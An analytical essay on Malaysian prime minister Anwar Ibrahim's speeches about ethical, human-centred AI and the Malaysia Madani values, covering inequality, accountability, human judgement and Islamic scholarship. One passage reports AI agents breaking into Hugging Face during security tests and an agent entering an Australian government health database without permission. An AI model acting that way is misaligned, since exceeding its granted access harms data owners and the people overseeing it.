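# Anwar Ibrahim on ethical, human-centred AI and the Malaysia Madani framework

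## What is Malaysia Madani, and how does Anwar connect AI to it?

Anwar Ibrahim (born 1947) has been prime minister of Malaysia since November 2022. He is also finance minister, a post he first held from 1991 to 1998. In speeches since 2024 he has argued that moral values should govern artificial intelligence, that its benefits should reach everyone, and that humans should keep the final judgement. He ties this to Malaysia Madani, the framework of six values under which his government presents its whole programme. His government wants Malaysia to be an "AI Nation" by 2030 and has a five-pillar plan for this, the AI Nation Framework. It has also drafted an AI Governance Bill, which had not reached Parliament as of late November 2026.

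Anwar came to politics through religious activism. As a young man he led the Malaysian Islamic Youth Movement, and he later co-founded the International Institute of Islamic Thought in the United States. In *The Making of Anwar Ibrahim's "Humane Economy"*, the political economist Khoo Boo Teik (2021) finds that Anwar's early Islamic thought already included economic ideas and that his later economic thought still drew on Islam. Khoo therefore rejects two popular images of him, as a radical Islamist with no interest in economics and as the market reformer of the 1997 financial crisis who had left Islam behind. Anwar has also long been interested in dialogue between civilisations. When Universiti Malaya (2025) marked thirty years since it brought Islamic and Confucian scholars together, its vice-chancellor greeted him as a lifelong advocate of such dialogue.

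### The word and its history

"Madani" comes from the Arabic for city and means civil or civic. It also recalls Medina, the city where the Prophet Muhammad founded a community, and in Malay it has come to suggest "civilised" as well. The philosopher Osman Bakar (1997), in *Agama dan Budaya Teras Masyarakat Madani*, traced a scholarly use back to the medieval Muslim thinker al-Farabi and compared it with Aristotle's idea of the political animal. The newspaper columnist Wong Chun Wai (2023), in *Making civil society real*, pointed to the Medina Charter, which bound together communities of different religions and ethnic groups. The charter is a convenient precedent for Malaysia, a Muslim-majority country with large minorities.

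Anwar brought the term *madani* into politics as deputy prime minister, when he used the phrase *masyarakat madani* ("madani society") in a speech at the Istiqlal Festival in Jakarta on 26 September 1995. Muslih treats the phrase as a translation of "civil society" by way of an Arabic expression, which Wong credits to the Malaysian scholar Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas. Mohd Faizal Musa's *The Evolution of Madani* (2024) gives the fullest account of the speech. Anwar said that Islam had introduced the ideals of social justice and democratic civil society, but that Malay rulers had gone on violating people's rights even after Islam arrived. He also said that a society needed freedom of thought to cope with globalisation and did not need to become secular to succeed.

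Anwar Ibrahim published *The Asian Renaissance* a year later, in 1996. It is a collection of speeches and articles, with a chapter on democracy and civil society. In a review, Taha Jabir al-'Alwani (1997) summarised its central idea as a revival of the spiritual truths in Asia's own religions, in deliberate contrast to the European Renaissance. Anwar also denied that economic choices can be separated from ethics or reduced to quantities. Al-'Alwani called Anwar a "close friend and brother", so the review is more reliable on what the book argues than on whether the argument is sound.

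Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister, dismissed Anwar in 1998. According to Mohd Faizal Musa, "madani" then became merely a synonym for civil society, though Anwar's supporters preserved the broader idea. Anwar, then leader of the opposition, revived it in October 2022 when he launched the book *SCRIPT for a Better Malaysia* (2022). SCRIPT stands for sustainability, care and compassion, respect, innovation, prosperity and trust. Mohd Faizal Musa thinks the futures scholar Ziauddin Sardar probably helped with the book, which is plausible because it quotes him often. Anwar became prime minister within two months of the launch, and in January 2023 he adopted the framework as government policy under the name Malaysia Madani.

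Anwar sees Madani as a continuation of his 1995 idea. In *30 Years After The Asian Renaissance* (2023), a lecture at the University of the Philippines, he said that what he wrote in the 1990s remained valid, and he described Madani as a "philosophy of nationhood". Both versions share a concern with justice and a "humane economy". But the core values that Mohd Faizal Musa lists for the 1995 speech are morality, justice, equality and dialogue, and neither these four nor freedom of thought are among Madani's present six.

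### The six values

The government's Malay names for the values supply the letters of MADANI. The meanings below condense the definitions in Anwar's 2022 book.

| Value | Malay name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | *kemampanan* | Keeping nature, communities and families in balance, with later generations in mind |
| Prosperity | *kesejahteraan* | All-round wellbeing, in which material growth goes together with spiritual fulfilment |
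| Innovation | *daya cipta* | Deliberate, creative design that makes something better, rather than novelty for its own sake |
| Respect | *hormat* | Human dignity, which everyone is owed whether or not they return it |
| Trust | *keyakinan* | Confidence that leaders earn by what they do |
| Compassion | *ihsan* | Taking on another person's pain and acting to relieve it |

The main Malay word for trust in Anwar's book is *amanah*, which he defines as a vow of moral responsibility. The government's policy instead uses *keyakinan*, which means confidence. People can have confidence in something that does not deserve it, whereas *amanah* places an obligation on whoever is trusted.

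In July 2023 Anwar added an economic programme, the Madani Economy. *Madani Economy To Boost Malaysian Economy, Improve Quality Of Life*, a report by the national news agency Bernama, described it as a plan to make the country more competitive and let ordinary people share in the revenue.

### Is it more than a slogan?

Malaysians had reason to be wary, because earlier governments had launched similar campaigns. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia Madani* (2023) called the launch "government by slogan" and listed its predecessors: Vision 2020, Islam Hadhari, 1Malaysia (which Najib Razak's government put on everything from sundry shops to cash handouts) and Keluarga Malaysia. The Vibes' *Malaysia Madani faces danger of being another empty slogan* (2023) reported that Bersih, a coalition that campaigns for clean elections, welcomed the agenda but warned that many citizens feared another empty slogan.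 Wong liked the idea but said it would waste public money if it stayed in campus seminars.

There are signs that the message did not get through. In The Star's *Nostalgia knot* (2024), the organisers of discussion sessions with young Malays wrote that participants often could not see what Madani contributed to the country and connected instead with another national concept, 1Malaysia. An opinion column, Twentytwo13's *Ministers, ministries told to amplify 'Rancakkan Madani'*, claimed that civil servants and students struggled to define the term or recall the six values. Neither source is a survey. The Star's *Hadi Awang calls Malaysia Madani a 'mere slogan'* (2025) reports a different criticism. In a party speech in September 2025, Abdul Hadi Awang, president of the Islamist party PAS, called Madani a mere slogan and said that true madani means Islam holding the authority to govern.

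Better publicity could fix poor recall of the values, but their breadth is harder to fix. A list that contains both prosperity and compassion, and both innovation and sustainability, can justify almost any decision after the fact. The government's own publicity makes this worse, because if every programme can be matched to a value, the values don't rule any programme out. According to The Sun's *Malaysia Madani logos to feature in all government programmes*, the government's spokesman said that every programme should align with the relevant values and display their logos.

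Defenders reply that the values are meant to be universal. Aliran's *Decoding Madani*, published by a Malaysian civil-rights group, argues that respect, trust and compassion can bridge religious and ethnic divides because anyone can practise them. At a public service convention in 2025, one speaker gave examples from office work, saying that switching off the air conditioning in an empty room is sustainability and taking an iPad to a meeting instead of heavy files is innovation. "Where is the politics in that?" he asked (Bernama, 2025). He added that the Public Service Department had introduced a training module on Madani that every civil servant must complete.

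This shows that the values are easy to apply when nothing conflicts with them, which the critics never denied. Anwar's own words offer a better reply. In the 2022 book, he tells policymakers to watch for "deeper contradictions" between efficiency and a culture of care. He went further in the Philippines lecture, saying that growth must never come at the expense of justice, compassion and moral uprightness. This is a priority rule a minister could break. It still leaves much open, since hardly any real policy trades growth for compassion so plainly, and Anwar doesn't rank the other values.

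### From the Madani Economy to AI

Anwar had already written about AI in his 2022 book, mostly as something to prepare for. He discussed automation replacing jobs, legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars, "racist AI" as a source of social tension, and what would happen to care once robots and AI entered healthcare. He also repeatedly promised rural internet access. By 2023, Jabatan Digital Negara, the national digital department, had a slide presentation with AI and Malaysia Madani under one heading.

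Anwar connected AI to Malaysia Madani in Lima on 14 November 2024, at the business summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. He said that an emerging economy that wants to stay competitive needs a "quantum leap", and that "AI is, of course, the answer for now". He then discussed the digital divide, the gap between people who have the access and skills to use digital technology and people who do not. APEC's *Nine Quotes from Malaysia Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim* (2024) quotes him as saying that the Madani Economy "talks about trust, humanity, justice, democratization of access", and that Malaysia cannot talk about these things unless urban, rural and heartland areas all get the same opportunities. This requires more spending on infrastructure, and The Star's *Apec 2024* (2024) reports that he said there should be no second thoughts about it.

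The news reports differ from APEC's version on one important word. Bernama reports Anwar as saying that nobody can talk about "the modern economy" without trust, humanity and justice, which would make it a general remark about fairness with no mention of Madani. APEC's version is more likely to be right. In it, he refers to the Madani economy twice, once in Malay word order ("Economy Madani") and once in English order. It is hard to see how a transcriber would get that from "modern economy", whereas mistaking "Madani" for "modern" would be easy.

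The government has promised wide access as part of its economic programme, and it is relying on AI for growth. Anwar's argument is roughly that this growth strategy will break the promise if the countryside lacks a good internet connection. The argument assumes that AI mostly benefits people who have one, which Anwar does not say but which is plausible. He says less about skills, though a fibre cable does little for a farmer who cannot use the service it carries. In Lima, when he discussed training, he spoke of "a core of our competent young professionals" who would help to plan the technology. He also named ethics and data protection as concerns, without saying what either would require.

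He returned to the theme at APEC a year later. The Star's *PM calls for mindful development* (2025) reported that he urged member economies to look at access and the digital divide so that nobody faces discrimination in using new technology. He also said data centre growth must keep pace with the green agenda and the duty to future generations.

### An illustration: AI and welfare payments

The following example, which is not Anwar's, illustrates what the values would demand of an actual system. Suppose a welfare department uses an AI model to decide who gets monthly cash aid. The model uses each application to estimate the probability, *p*, that the household qualifies. The department pays households with *p* above some cut-off and refuses the rest.

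In his book, Anwar compares compassion to zakat, the alms that Islam makes compulsory, and calls it "both a duty to give and a right to receive". If aid is a right, wrongly refusing a poor family is worse than wrongly paying one that could have managed, and the cut-off should reflect that. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that a family needs aid, *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal and *W* the harm of a wrongful payment. The expected harm is *p* × *R* if the department refuses the family and (1 − *p*) × *W* if it pays, so it should pay whenever *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *R*). If the department considers the two mistakes equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If it considers a wrongful refusal four times worse, the cut-off falls to 0.2, and a family rated at 0.3 is paid. Compassion is a reason to lower the cut-off, but it doesn't determine by how much.

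The duty to give also covers people who never apply. A model can only score the households in its data, and a family in the interior of Sabah with no internet connection may not be among them. This is the Lima argument on a small scale. The department would have to find such families by sending field officers or matching government records, and matching records raises the data protection concern again. However, the book's chapter on compassion also proposes that institutions give people "social credits" for socially positive actions. If those credits ever fed into the score, the aid would start to look like a reward for good behaviour.

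Anwar writes in his book that a government that asks for trust loses it, and that the only way to build trust is through action people can see. By that standard, an official assurance that the welfare model is accurate would not earn trust. The department could run the model alongside its human officers for six months before letting it decide anything, and publish the error rates of both for each district. It would have to give every refused family the reason, in a language they read, and the name of an officer with the power to reverse the decision. A friendly app might produce plenty of *keyakinan* while the department kept the error rate secret, but *amanah* would not allow that secrecy.

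For the data centres Anwar spoke about in 2025, sustainability is a question of electricity. A program that scores application forms uses very little, and the wider meaning in his book, keeping communities and families going over time, is harder to meet here. A model trained on last year's incomes will produce wrong scores for a district that flooded last month, so someone has to keep checking and retraining it, and the department has to pay for that every year. In line with Anwar's remark in the book that more technology "is not always the answer", the department should also keep a paper form and enough experienced staff to take over when the system fails.

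The money also has to last, which brings sustainability into conflict with compassion. Suppose 1,000 families fall between the two cut-offs, with an average *p* of 0.3. If the estimates are accurate, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 gets aid to about 300 families who qualify and 700 who do not. Under Anwar's rule from the Philippines lecture, the government may not turn the 300 away for the sake of growth. It is less clear how the rule applies if including them means a smaller payment for everyone or a fund that runs out in October. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and Anwar is the minister who draws up Malaysia's budget.

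## Whom does Anwar say AI should serve, and what should stay with humans?

Since August 2025 Anwar has repeatedly argued that AI must serve everyone, that whoever holds power over it must answer for how they use it, and that human judgement must remain paramount. He bases the first two claims mostly on Malaysian experience. His argument for the third is philosophical and has a gap.

### A tool for the few, or a force for all

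Anwar set out the AI Nation Framework in his keynote to the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in Kuala Lumpur on 12 August 2025. Bernama's *PM Anwar Outlines Five Pillars For Malaysia's AI Nation Framework* (2025) lists the pillars as forward-looking policies, an agile and digitally fluent workforce, secure digital infrastructure, digital trust, and strategic investment through partnerships with business and other countries. The Ministry of Digital would lead the work, centred on the National AI Office, a coordinating body the government had set up in December 2024. Anwar said AI would work for every Malaysian and not be "a tool for the few". He said it could also help small businesses and rural communities across ASEAN, which has nearly 700 million people, and widen access to healthcare, education and justice.

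The five pillars don't secure any of this by themselves, because a government that cared only about growth would also want them. The workforce pillar comes closest to a promise about who benefits, but it leaves out people outside the workforce, such as a pensioner who has to renew a document online.

Eleven days later, Anwar spoke at a government outreach event in Nilai, south of the capital. According to Bernama's *Digital Transformation Must Be Balanced With Strong Values, Identity* (2025), he said that AI should not widen the gap between rich and poor, or between people who know about AI and people who don't. He also called AI "not easy, not cheap" and warned of a "productivity paradox", in which a country spends heavily on digital technology without raising productivity or improving public services. This is less inspiring than the summit speech but more useful, because it describes how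 the policy could fail. If a ministry buys an AI system and clinic queues stay as long as before, the policy has failed by Anwar's own standard.

His standard of fairness is less clear. At Multimedia University in Cyberjaya on 18 August he had said that Malaysia must "raise the ceiling" of its technological capacity and "raise the floor" so that people at the grassroots benefit too. He also wanted the gaps between town and country and between rich and poor to stop widening. Malaysia could raise the floor and still see those gaps widen. Suppose AI raises a rural shopkeeper's income from RM2,000 a month to RM2,200, and an engineer's in Kuala Lumpur from RM10,000 to RM13,000. The shopkeeper earns a tenth more, but the gap between them has grown from RM8,000 to RM10,800. By April 2026, when he launched an AI laboratory for the Chinese company Huawei, he wanted the gap to shrink. The Star's *From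 users to builders* (2026) quotes him as saying that digital policy must help to narrow it, and that shared prosperity "cannot remain a slogan".

Anwar objects to the wider gap, even if the shopkeeper is better off, because of what he thinks growth is for. At the Huawei launch he called digital transformation "counterproductive" if it pursues only material progress and makes society more unequal. At a trade expo in Hangzhou in September 2026 he asked what purpose rapid AI growth would serve for humanity if it only widened the gap between rich and developing countries. This will not persuade someone who thinks the shopkeeper's extra RM200 is purpose enough. A better reason to worry about the gap is that money and control over technology tend to go together, so the people who gain most also set the terms for everyone else. Migrant Times' *PM Anwar Warns AI Could Widen Inequality Across Asia*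 (2026) reported that Anwar raised both concerns at the Future of Asia forum in Tokyo on 10 June 2026, warning that AI could widen inequality and concentrate power.

### "Piratisation" and the technology giants

Anwar made his most concrete argument about power in the Cyberjaya speech, at the launch of the university's faculty of AI and engineering. He compared AI spending with Malaysia's past privatisations, some of which, he said, were "more like 'piratisation'" because they bypassed proper processes. Malay Mail reported him saying that many of the companies that won those projects made major losses, which became national debts that the people had to bear. He had a practical reason to raise the subject, because his government had by then set aside tens of billions of ringgit for AI and related work across several ministries and in schools. He also had direct experience of it, as finance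 minister for much of the period of Malaysia's big privatisations, which ran from the 1980s through the 1990s.

The comparison applies well to anything the state buys. A company that wins a contract without proper scrutiny keeps the profit if the project works, and the public pays if it fails. An AI failure may also be harder to notice than a railway that stops running, because a model that wrongly refuses one family in ten could go on doing so for years.

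It works less well for the large foreign technology companies, whose power does not depend on Malaysian contracts. The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Anwar told ASEAN in Manila in November 2026 that it must not let the commercial interests of a handful of global companies shape the future of AI, because the technology increasingly influences economies and national security. Addressing ASEAN makes sense because a bloc of nearly 700 million people has more bargaining power than Malaysia has alone.

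Anwar's Manila argument relies on governments to restrain companies, but in the Cyberjaya privatisation story government was part of the problem, because nobody can bypass the state's procedures without help or neglect from inside the state. Giving ministers more power over AI is therefore not enough. Auditors, courts or Parliament would also have to be able to check the ministers, and "good governance", the phrase Anwar used in Cyberjaya, doesn't specify which of them would do it or with what powers.

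Anwar's criticism of the West raises a similar problem. Malay Mail's *'The rules will be made in Malaysia'* reports that he warned at the Huawei launch that AI and the major technology firms could become instruments of Western geopolitical dominance. Huawei is also a technology giant, and a Malaysian regulator may find it as hard to get answers from Huawei as from a Californian company. The headline's promise that Malaysia will make the rules is a better principle than the complaint about the West, because it would apply to Huawei too. Six weeks later, in Tokyo, Anwar was more even-handed and urged countries not to treat every technical standard as a sign of national allegiance or every dependency as a choice of sides.

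### The Tokyo lecture

Anwar made his fullest case for human judgement in "Humanity in a Human-Machine Civilisation", a lecture at the University of Tokyo on 9 June 2026. About 400 students, staff and guests attended, according to the University of Tokyo's *Special Lecture by H.E Anwar Ibrahim, Prime Minister of Malaysia* (2026). Weekly Echo's *Anwar Ibrahim Frames Artificial Intelligence Debate* quotes the lecture at length. He introduced the theme of sincerity by citing the Japanese poet Masaoka Shiki, who believed that poetry must stay faithful to real life, and the line in *King Lear* about speaking what we feel, not what we ought to say.

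He then turned to Watsuji Tetsurō, a twentieth-century moral philosopher who pointed out that *ningen*, the Japanese word for a human being, is written with two characters that suggest a person and the space between persons. Anwar concluded that a human being is never "a solitary figure standing apart from the world", and that family, community, history and affection make people who they are.

According to Anwar, AI systems are now entering that space between people, and their fluency in imitating human interaction "can be a dangerous disguise". He said a machine may offer words of comfort "without knowing grief" or draft an apology without having wronged anyone, but it will never watch a parent grow old. In a Facebook post about the lecture, reported in Business Today's *Malaysia's AI Ambition Must Be Guided By Human Values*, he added that AI cannot genuinely experience love, loss or remorse.

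Anwar said that earlier technological revolutions displaced manual labour, while this one threatens jobs that consist of thinking and deciding. People who used to create things may become curators, choosing from what a machine has produced. He thought the "ruthless pursuit of efficiency" could strip away people's humanity, and contrasted it with the Japanese value of *omoiyari*, or consideration for others.

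After discussing work, Anwar turned to power. He warned that a platform introduced as a tool may come to carry a "logic of dominion", in which some people watch, decide and make the rules while others have to live by them. This warning is more precise than his complaint about a handful of companies. If a country runs its schools on one firm's software, for example, that firm decides what the software records about each pupil and what a teacher can switch off, so the schools lose control even if no one planned to dominate them.

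Anwar based the lecture's conclusion on the idea that AI's purposes are not yet fixed and that laws, institutions, markets, universities and "moral courage" will shape them. He said a country should therefore want to be able to choose where to use AI, where to limit it and where "human judgement must remain paramount" (quoted in Anuar, 2026, *AI Progress Must Be Grounded In Humanity, Ethics And Values*). He called this "the better ambition", apparently meaning better than a race for speed and scale. He finished by asking for institutions that remain answerable to human beings, and he named conscience, responsibility, integrity and care for one another as things that "no machine can inherit on our behalf".

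### Does a machine that cannot grieve judge worse?

Anwar moves from what machines cannot feel to what they should not decide, and the second does not follow from the first. His own example of the apology shows where the argument works. To apologise is to own up to a wrong. If a hospital's chatbot says sorry for a botched operation, it has done nothing wrong and has nothing to own up to, so the patient has not really had an apology, however good the wording. (A surgeon who gets help with the wording and means what she sends has apologised.)

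Reading a scan is different, because the patient wants to know whether there is a tumour, and having lost a parent seems to have little to do with finding one. A program might find tumours more often than a radiologist. If the program missed 5 tumours in every 100 and doctors missed 10, always going by the doctors' reading would mean 50 more missed tumours among 1,000 patients with cancer.

A defender of Anwar could reply that experience improves some judgements. For example, a welfare officer who grew up poor may guess that an applicant is too ashamed to mention a debt. That is quite possible, but it is a factual claim about one kind of decision. Comparing the officers' mistakes with the machine's would test it.

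The argument needs a premise about accountability. When a decision can seriously harm someone, somebody must be able to give the reasons for it, take the blame if it was wrong and put it right. A machine that feels no remorse and has no licence or salary to lose cannot take blame in any way that matters, even when it is more accurate than the doctors. In *来自数贸会的三点思考，专治AI焦虑*, a Chinese newspaper report from the Hangzhou expo, 朱 (2026) notes that doctors have licences and professional insurance, so a patient can trace an error to a particular person, whereas an AI system is not a legal person and leaves the patient with nobody to hold responsible.

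Even that premise shows only that some human must answer for the decision, not that a human must make it. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026), holds that responsibility for harm stays with the developer and the operator and never passes to the system. Under such a rule, a machine could decide every case alone while a ministry was held responsible for the mistakes, much as a building's owner is responsible for an automatic lift. To keep human judgement paramount, Anwar needs the stronger premise that a person whose life a decision will change is owed another person who has considered the case and could have decided it differently. Watsuji would have been a good basis for this premise. If people exist in relation to one another, then a family refused by a model has nobody to argue with,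 and that is a loss even if the refusal was correct.

Anwar asks for answerable institutions and says that a machine cannot inherit responsibility. These points partly support his conclusion about human judgement, but in the reported passages he never explains why an answerable institution could not hand the decision to a machine. Without that explanation, his conclusion is an assertion.

His remark about curators could help him here, although it was about jobs. An official who approves 200 machine recommendations a day is formally responsible for them but has judged almost nothing. Keeping human judgement paramount would mean giving that official enough time to read each file and the authority to disagree with the machine without justifying it to a supervisor each time. This would be expensive and would give up much of the efficiency that made the machine attractive.

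He also gives no test for deciding where to limit AI. He wants it to support teachers, doctors, farmers and civil servants, yet he says the challenge becomes "immense" when AI enters schools, hospitals and public institutions, as Malay Mail reported. One could build a rough test from the lecture. Humans should keep the acts whose whole point is the relationship, and the decisions in which one side holds power over the other. AI could do other tasks if it is accurate enough. A farmer could then trust a program to spot leaf disease, but a school could not let one expel a pupil. In a hospital, a program might read the scan while a doctor breaks the news.

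### What danger does he have in mind?

Early in his premiership, Anwar launched AI for Rakyat ("AI for the people"), a free four-hour online course, at Universiti Putra Malaysia. He told the audience there was no need to fear AI, because it would not dehumanise people who embraced it with values. Marketing-Interactive's *Embrace AI or be left behind, says PM Anwar Ibrahim* reported that he also addressed fears of synthetic humans replacing real ones. The risk he stressed was that Malaysia would adopt the technology too slowly. By May 2025, he was voicing broader concerns at a business forum in Kuala Lumpur, where Fortune (2025) reported that he and Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Minh Chính, were worried about AI's lack of values, the threat to jobs and the challenge to national sovereignty.

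Anwar's speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2026 sounds much more alarming. At the opening of the Global Digital Trade Expo, he warned that either we govern AI or AI will govern us. The timing made a dramatic reading more likely. Ten days earlier, The Star's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) had described how people inside the industry had revived the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control. A Tamil report by Malaysiakini (2026) placed his warning beside calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow down. It also described two break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had got into the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. Australia had just disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database without permission.

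That background comes from the reporter, and Anwar gave different reasons. He asked whether these technologies would let developing countries determine their own future or leave them dependent on technology designed elsewhere. He said this fear was neither imaginary nor exaggerated, and that he was worried about the wellbeing of regions, nations and communities. Sarawak Daily's English account, *PM Anwar Calls for Fairer Global Access to AI and Digital Trade* (2026), led with his call for cooperation against unequal access to technology. Differences in translation add to the confusion. Malaysiakini's Tamil quotation uses a verb for ruling or governing, which suits a speech about who sets the rules. The headline in Tamil Murasu (2026), a Singapore newspaper, is an instruction to "control" AI, which sounds more like a warning about runaway machines.

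So Anwar is warning mainly about dependence, and secondly about misuse. He worries that powerful states and firms will use AI to dominate others, and in his Facebook post about the Tokyo lecture he said that technologies associated with progress had enabled or worsened some of the world's current crises. He does not appear to be warning that people might lose control of the AI systems themselves. His change of tone is also less of a reversal than it seems, because in both the early assurance and the later warning he says that the outcome depends on what people do. *Malaysia perlu kuasai AI, bukan takutkan risikonya* (Noor, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still telling Malaysians to master AI and not reject it over its risks.

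The omission matters because of his claim in Tokyo that AI has only the purposes humans give it. If that is so, good laws and institutions should be enough to control it. This describes a ministry deciding whether to buy a scoring model fairly well, but it fits the break-ins badly. No law or public institution had given those agents the purpose of entering a government database, and the people running them either did not foresee it or could not prevent it.

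Anwar's remedy for dependence does not solve this problem either. On 3 December 2026 he said that Malaysia must develop its own technology and train local experts (Hazmi, 2026, *Malaysia cannot just be an AI technology user or imitator, says Anwar*). A Malaysian model would be subject to Malaysian law, but an agent built in Cyberjaya could break into a database as easily as one built in San Francisco. Training local experts might be the more useful half of the plan, if some of them learn to test such systems as well as build them.

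## What part do religion and civilisation play in his argument?

Anwar believes that an AI model carries the values of whoever made it, so he wants Malaysians to build AI as well as use it, and he wants Islamic scholarship to be part of what it learns. He is right that models are not neutral. He has said much less about who would decide what counts as an Islamic value, or how such a value should change what a developer does.

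### The Perlis argument

He made the basic argument in early May 2024, at a religious gathering in a mosque in the Malaysian state of Perlis. Free Malaysia Today's *Help shape AI with Malaysian values, says Anwar* (2024) reports that he said that if Malaysians do not master AI, those who control it, particularly in Western countries, will determine its values and morals. He expected AI to dominate government, defence, policing, immigration, business and agriculture. According to The Sun, he introduced this as one of the new challenges in understanding what *jihad*, or struggle, means in Malaysia.

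Anwar had just raised his concern with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. By Anwar's account, Nadella replied that it was up to Malaysians to master AI according to their own norms. Nadella had good reason to be reassuring, as he was in Malaysia to announce that Microsoft would invest US$2.2 billion there over four years, which The Star (2024) described as the company's largest investment in the country.

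The argument depends on what "master" means. Developers set a model's values mostly in training. They choose the texts it learns from, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which teach it when to refuse and which opinions to treat as controversial. Users can only give instructions to the finished model. A teacher in Perlis could become very good at this without changing any of the developer's choices. In the New Straits Times (2024) version of his reply, Nadella said Malaysians should make sure that people use AI software in line with local values, which leaves the developer's choices to Microsoft.

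As a middle course, a Malaysian team could take a model that its developer has published and train it further on the team's own examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, although the model keeps much of what it learned before. So a narrower version of Anwar's conclusion holds, that Malaysia needs some people who can train models even if many others can use them.

His government has promoted both. In July 2026, at the launch of AI Malaysia, the national AI entity, he urged young people to accept the free AI subscriptions described in The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). A subscription helps people learn to use a model, but ILMU 1.0, which Anwar launched in August 2025, comes closer to what he asked for in Perlis. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Anwar launches Malaysia's first multimodal AI model* (2025), YTL AI Labs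 developed it with Universiti Malaya and tailored it to Malay, English and local dialects. However, a model that speaks Malay does not necessarily have Malaysian values, and Malaysians who dislike ILMU's answers may have no more say over its training than over the training of Microsoft's models.

In Perlis Anwar also proposed a different remedy, which was to build "internal resistance", since Malaysians could not keep everything out. He recalled that some people had once opposed computers because of pornography. His advice is sensible for pornography, which people recognise when they see it, but a slanted answer about history or family life is harder to resist because the reader may not notice the slant.

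### Putting the heritage into the machine

Anwar came closest to a technical proposal on 1 June 2024, at a seminar in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. He asked for *turath*, the written heritage of Islamic scholarship, to be included in the text from which AI models learn. He argued that what AI systems "project and regurgitate" depends on the knowledge people have put into them, and that "right now, we are leaving it to the West" (New Straits Times, *Incorporate Islamic knowledge, Turath into AI, says Anwar*, 2024). Bernama's *Ai In Malaysia Needs To Apply 'turath Islam'* (2024) also reports him saying that people consider AI neutral because it can take in the whole corpus of knowledge and its answers appear complete.

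This is a better argument than the one in Perlis, because it includes a way for values to enter a model. A model trained on little Islamic scholarship will probably describe it badly. But adding the books might not change much. If a team digitised 10,000 volumes of 100,000 words each, those billion words would make up only one in every 10,000 words of a 10-trillion-word training set. The team could give the books more weight or use them in the later stage of training, but then someone would have to decide which answers the books support.

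A model can also learn what a book teaches without acting on it. At the seminar, Anwar launched a Malay translation of *Ihya' Ulumuddin*, the medieval scholar al-Ghazali's great work on religious life. A model trained on it could explain al-Ghazali's view of sincerity and still write a deceptive advertisement if asked.

In his remarks that day, Anwar also complained that social media offers knowledge in one to three minutes, whereas the Islamic tradition expects a student to read, digest and internalise it. The same objection applies to a chatbot trained on the *turath*. It might be more accurate than a video clip, but it would still give an answer in seconds.

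### What he asks of believers and developers

Anwar asks Muslims to learn AI while keeping their Islamic scholarship. He addressed about 2,000 people, including religious scholars and students, in Kerala, southern India, on 13 September 2026. Awani's *Dunia Islam perlu kuasai AI sambil pelihara nilai moral, warisan Islam* (2026) reports his warning that, without understanding AI, "we will be colonised by foreign powers" seeking to weaken Muslims' convictions. He said scholars could not stay apart from the technology, and that Muslims should not set aside the Quran, the Prophet's example or the works of leading scholars while mastering it.

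The appeal to scholars is useful whether or not the colonial comparison is fair. If a bank asks whether its automated loan product complies with Islamic law, a scholar who doesn't understand the product cannot give a reliable answer. Six days later, the government said it was ready to fund *pondok*, traditional Islamic schools, and encourage them to take up subjects such as AI, according to *Kerajaan perkasa pendidikan pondok, terapkan AI* (Mohd. Noor, 2026).

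On 6 October Anwar opened an international Quran recitation competition in Kuala Lumpur. According to Awani's *Penguasaan AI perlu berakar pada iman, akhlak* (2026), he called mastering AI a necessity and said that a Muslim community that neglected it would fall behind. He added that Muslims did not have to copy their understanding of AI wholesale from abroad, least of all from the West, and should root that understanding in faith, morals and character. The Star's *Tech advancement must not sideline faith, morals and culture, says PM* (2026) reports that in Putrajaya three weeks later he again linked the two, saying he wanted Malaysia to master AI and quantum computing while preserving its religious and cultural identity.

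He has not always singled out the West. In Nilai in August 2025, he said that simply copying what the United States, Europe or China produced would not protect Malaysians' faith, morals and culture, according to The Sun (2025). This version of his argument is stronger because Chinese developers also choose how their models answer. He added that Malaysia could take from every country, so he favours selective borrowing.

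His requests to developers are broader. Newswav's *Embrace AI but remember national values, urges PM* quotes him telling university students to create solutions "shaped by our own values, history, and institutions". He said this required an understanding of Malaysia's history, culture and arts as well as technical skill. At the AI Malaysia launch, he said he wanted the country to move from "made in Malaysia" to "made by Malaysia". People Matters' *Malaysia must balance AI progress with human values, home-grown capabilities* reports that large technology companies had told him Malaysian graduates needed stronger skills, and that he did not want universities to meet this demand at the expense of ethics.

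At that launch, he gave a specifically Malaysian reason, that people in a multiracial nation would lose their human dignity if religion and human values eroded. He probably meant that people learn to respect their neighbours partly through their own faith. If so, each community's ability to pass on its faith needs protecting, and a single set of religious values inside a national model could work against that.

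### The same argument for different audiences

Anwar names Islam most often when he speaks to Muslims. At the Kuala Lumpur business forum in May 2025, he spoke of human dignity, and The Star's *Malaysia must adopt AI but cannot forgo the right values, says PM* (2025) quotes him on teaching "what is just (from) what is oppressive". He also described the West differently there, pointing out that the United States was Malaysia's "number one" investor, Fortune reported. Bernama's *CHILDREN MUST MASTER AI WITHOUT NEGLECTING RELIGION AND CULTURE* (2025) reports that in Sarawak, where Muslims are a minority, he said young people must be proud of "their religion, culture and history". In Tokyo he drew on Japanese thinkers.

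At the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, Anwar drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argued that modern technology is above all a way of seeing the world, in which everything appears as stock waiting for use. People see a river as a supply of power and a forest as a supply of timber, and they can come to see one another in the same way. The welfare department in the earlier example might begin to see a hungry family as a score of 0.3.

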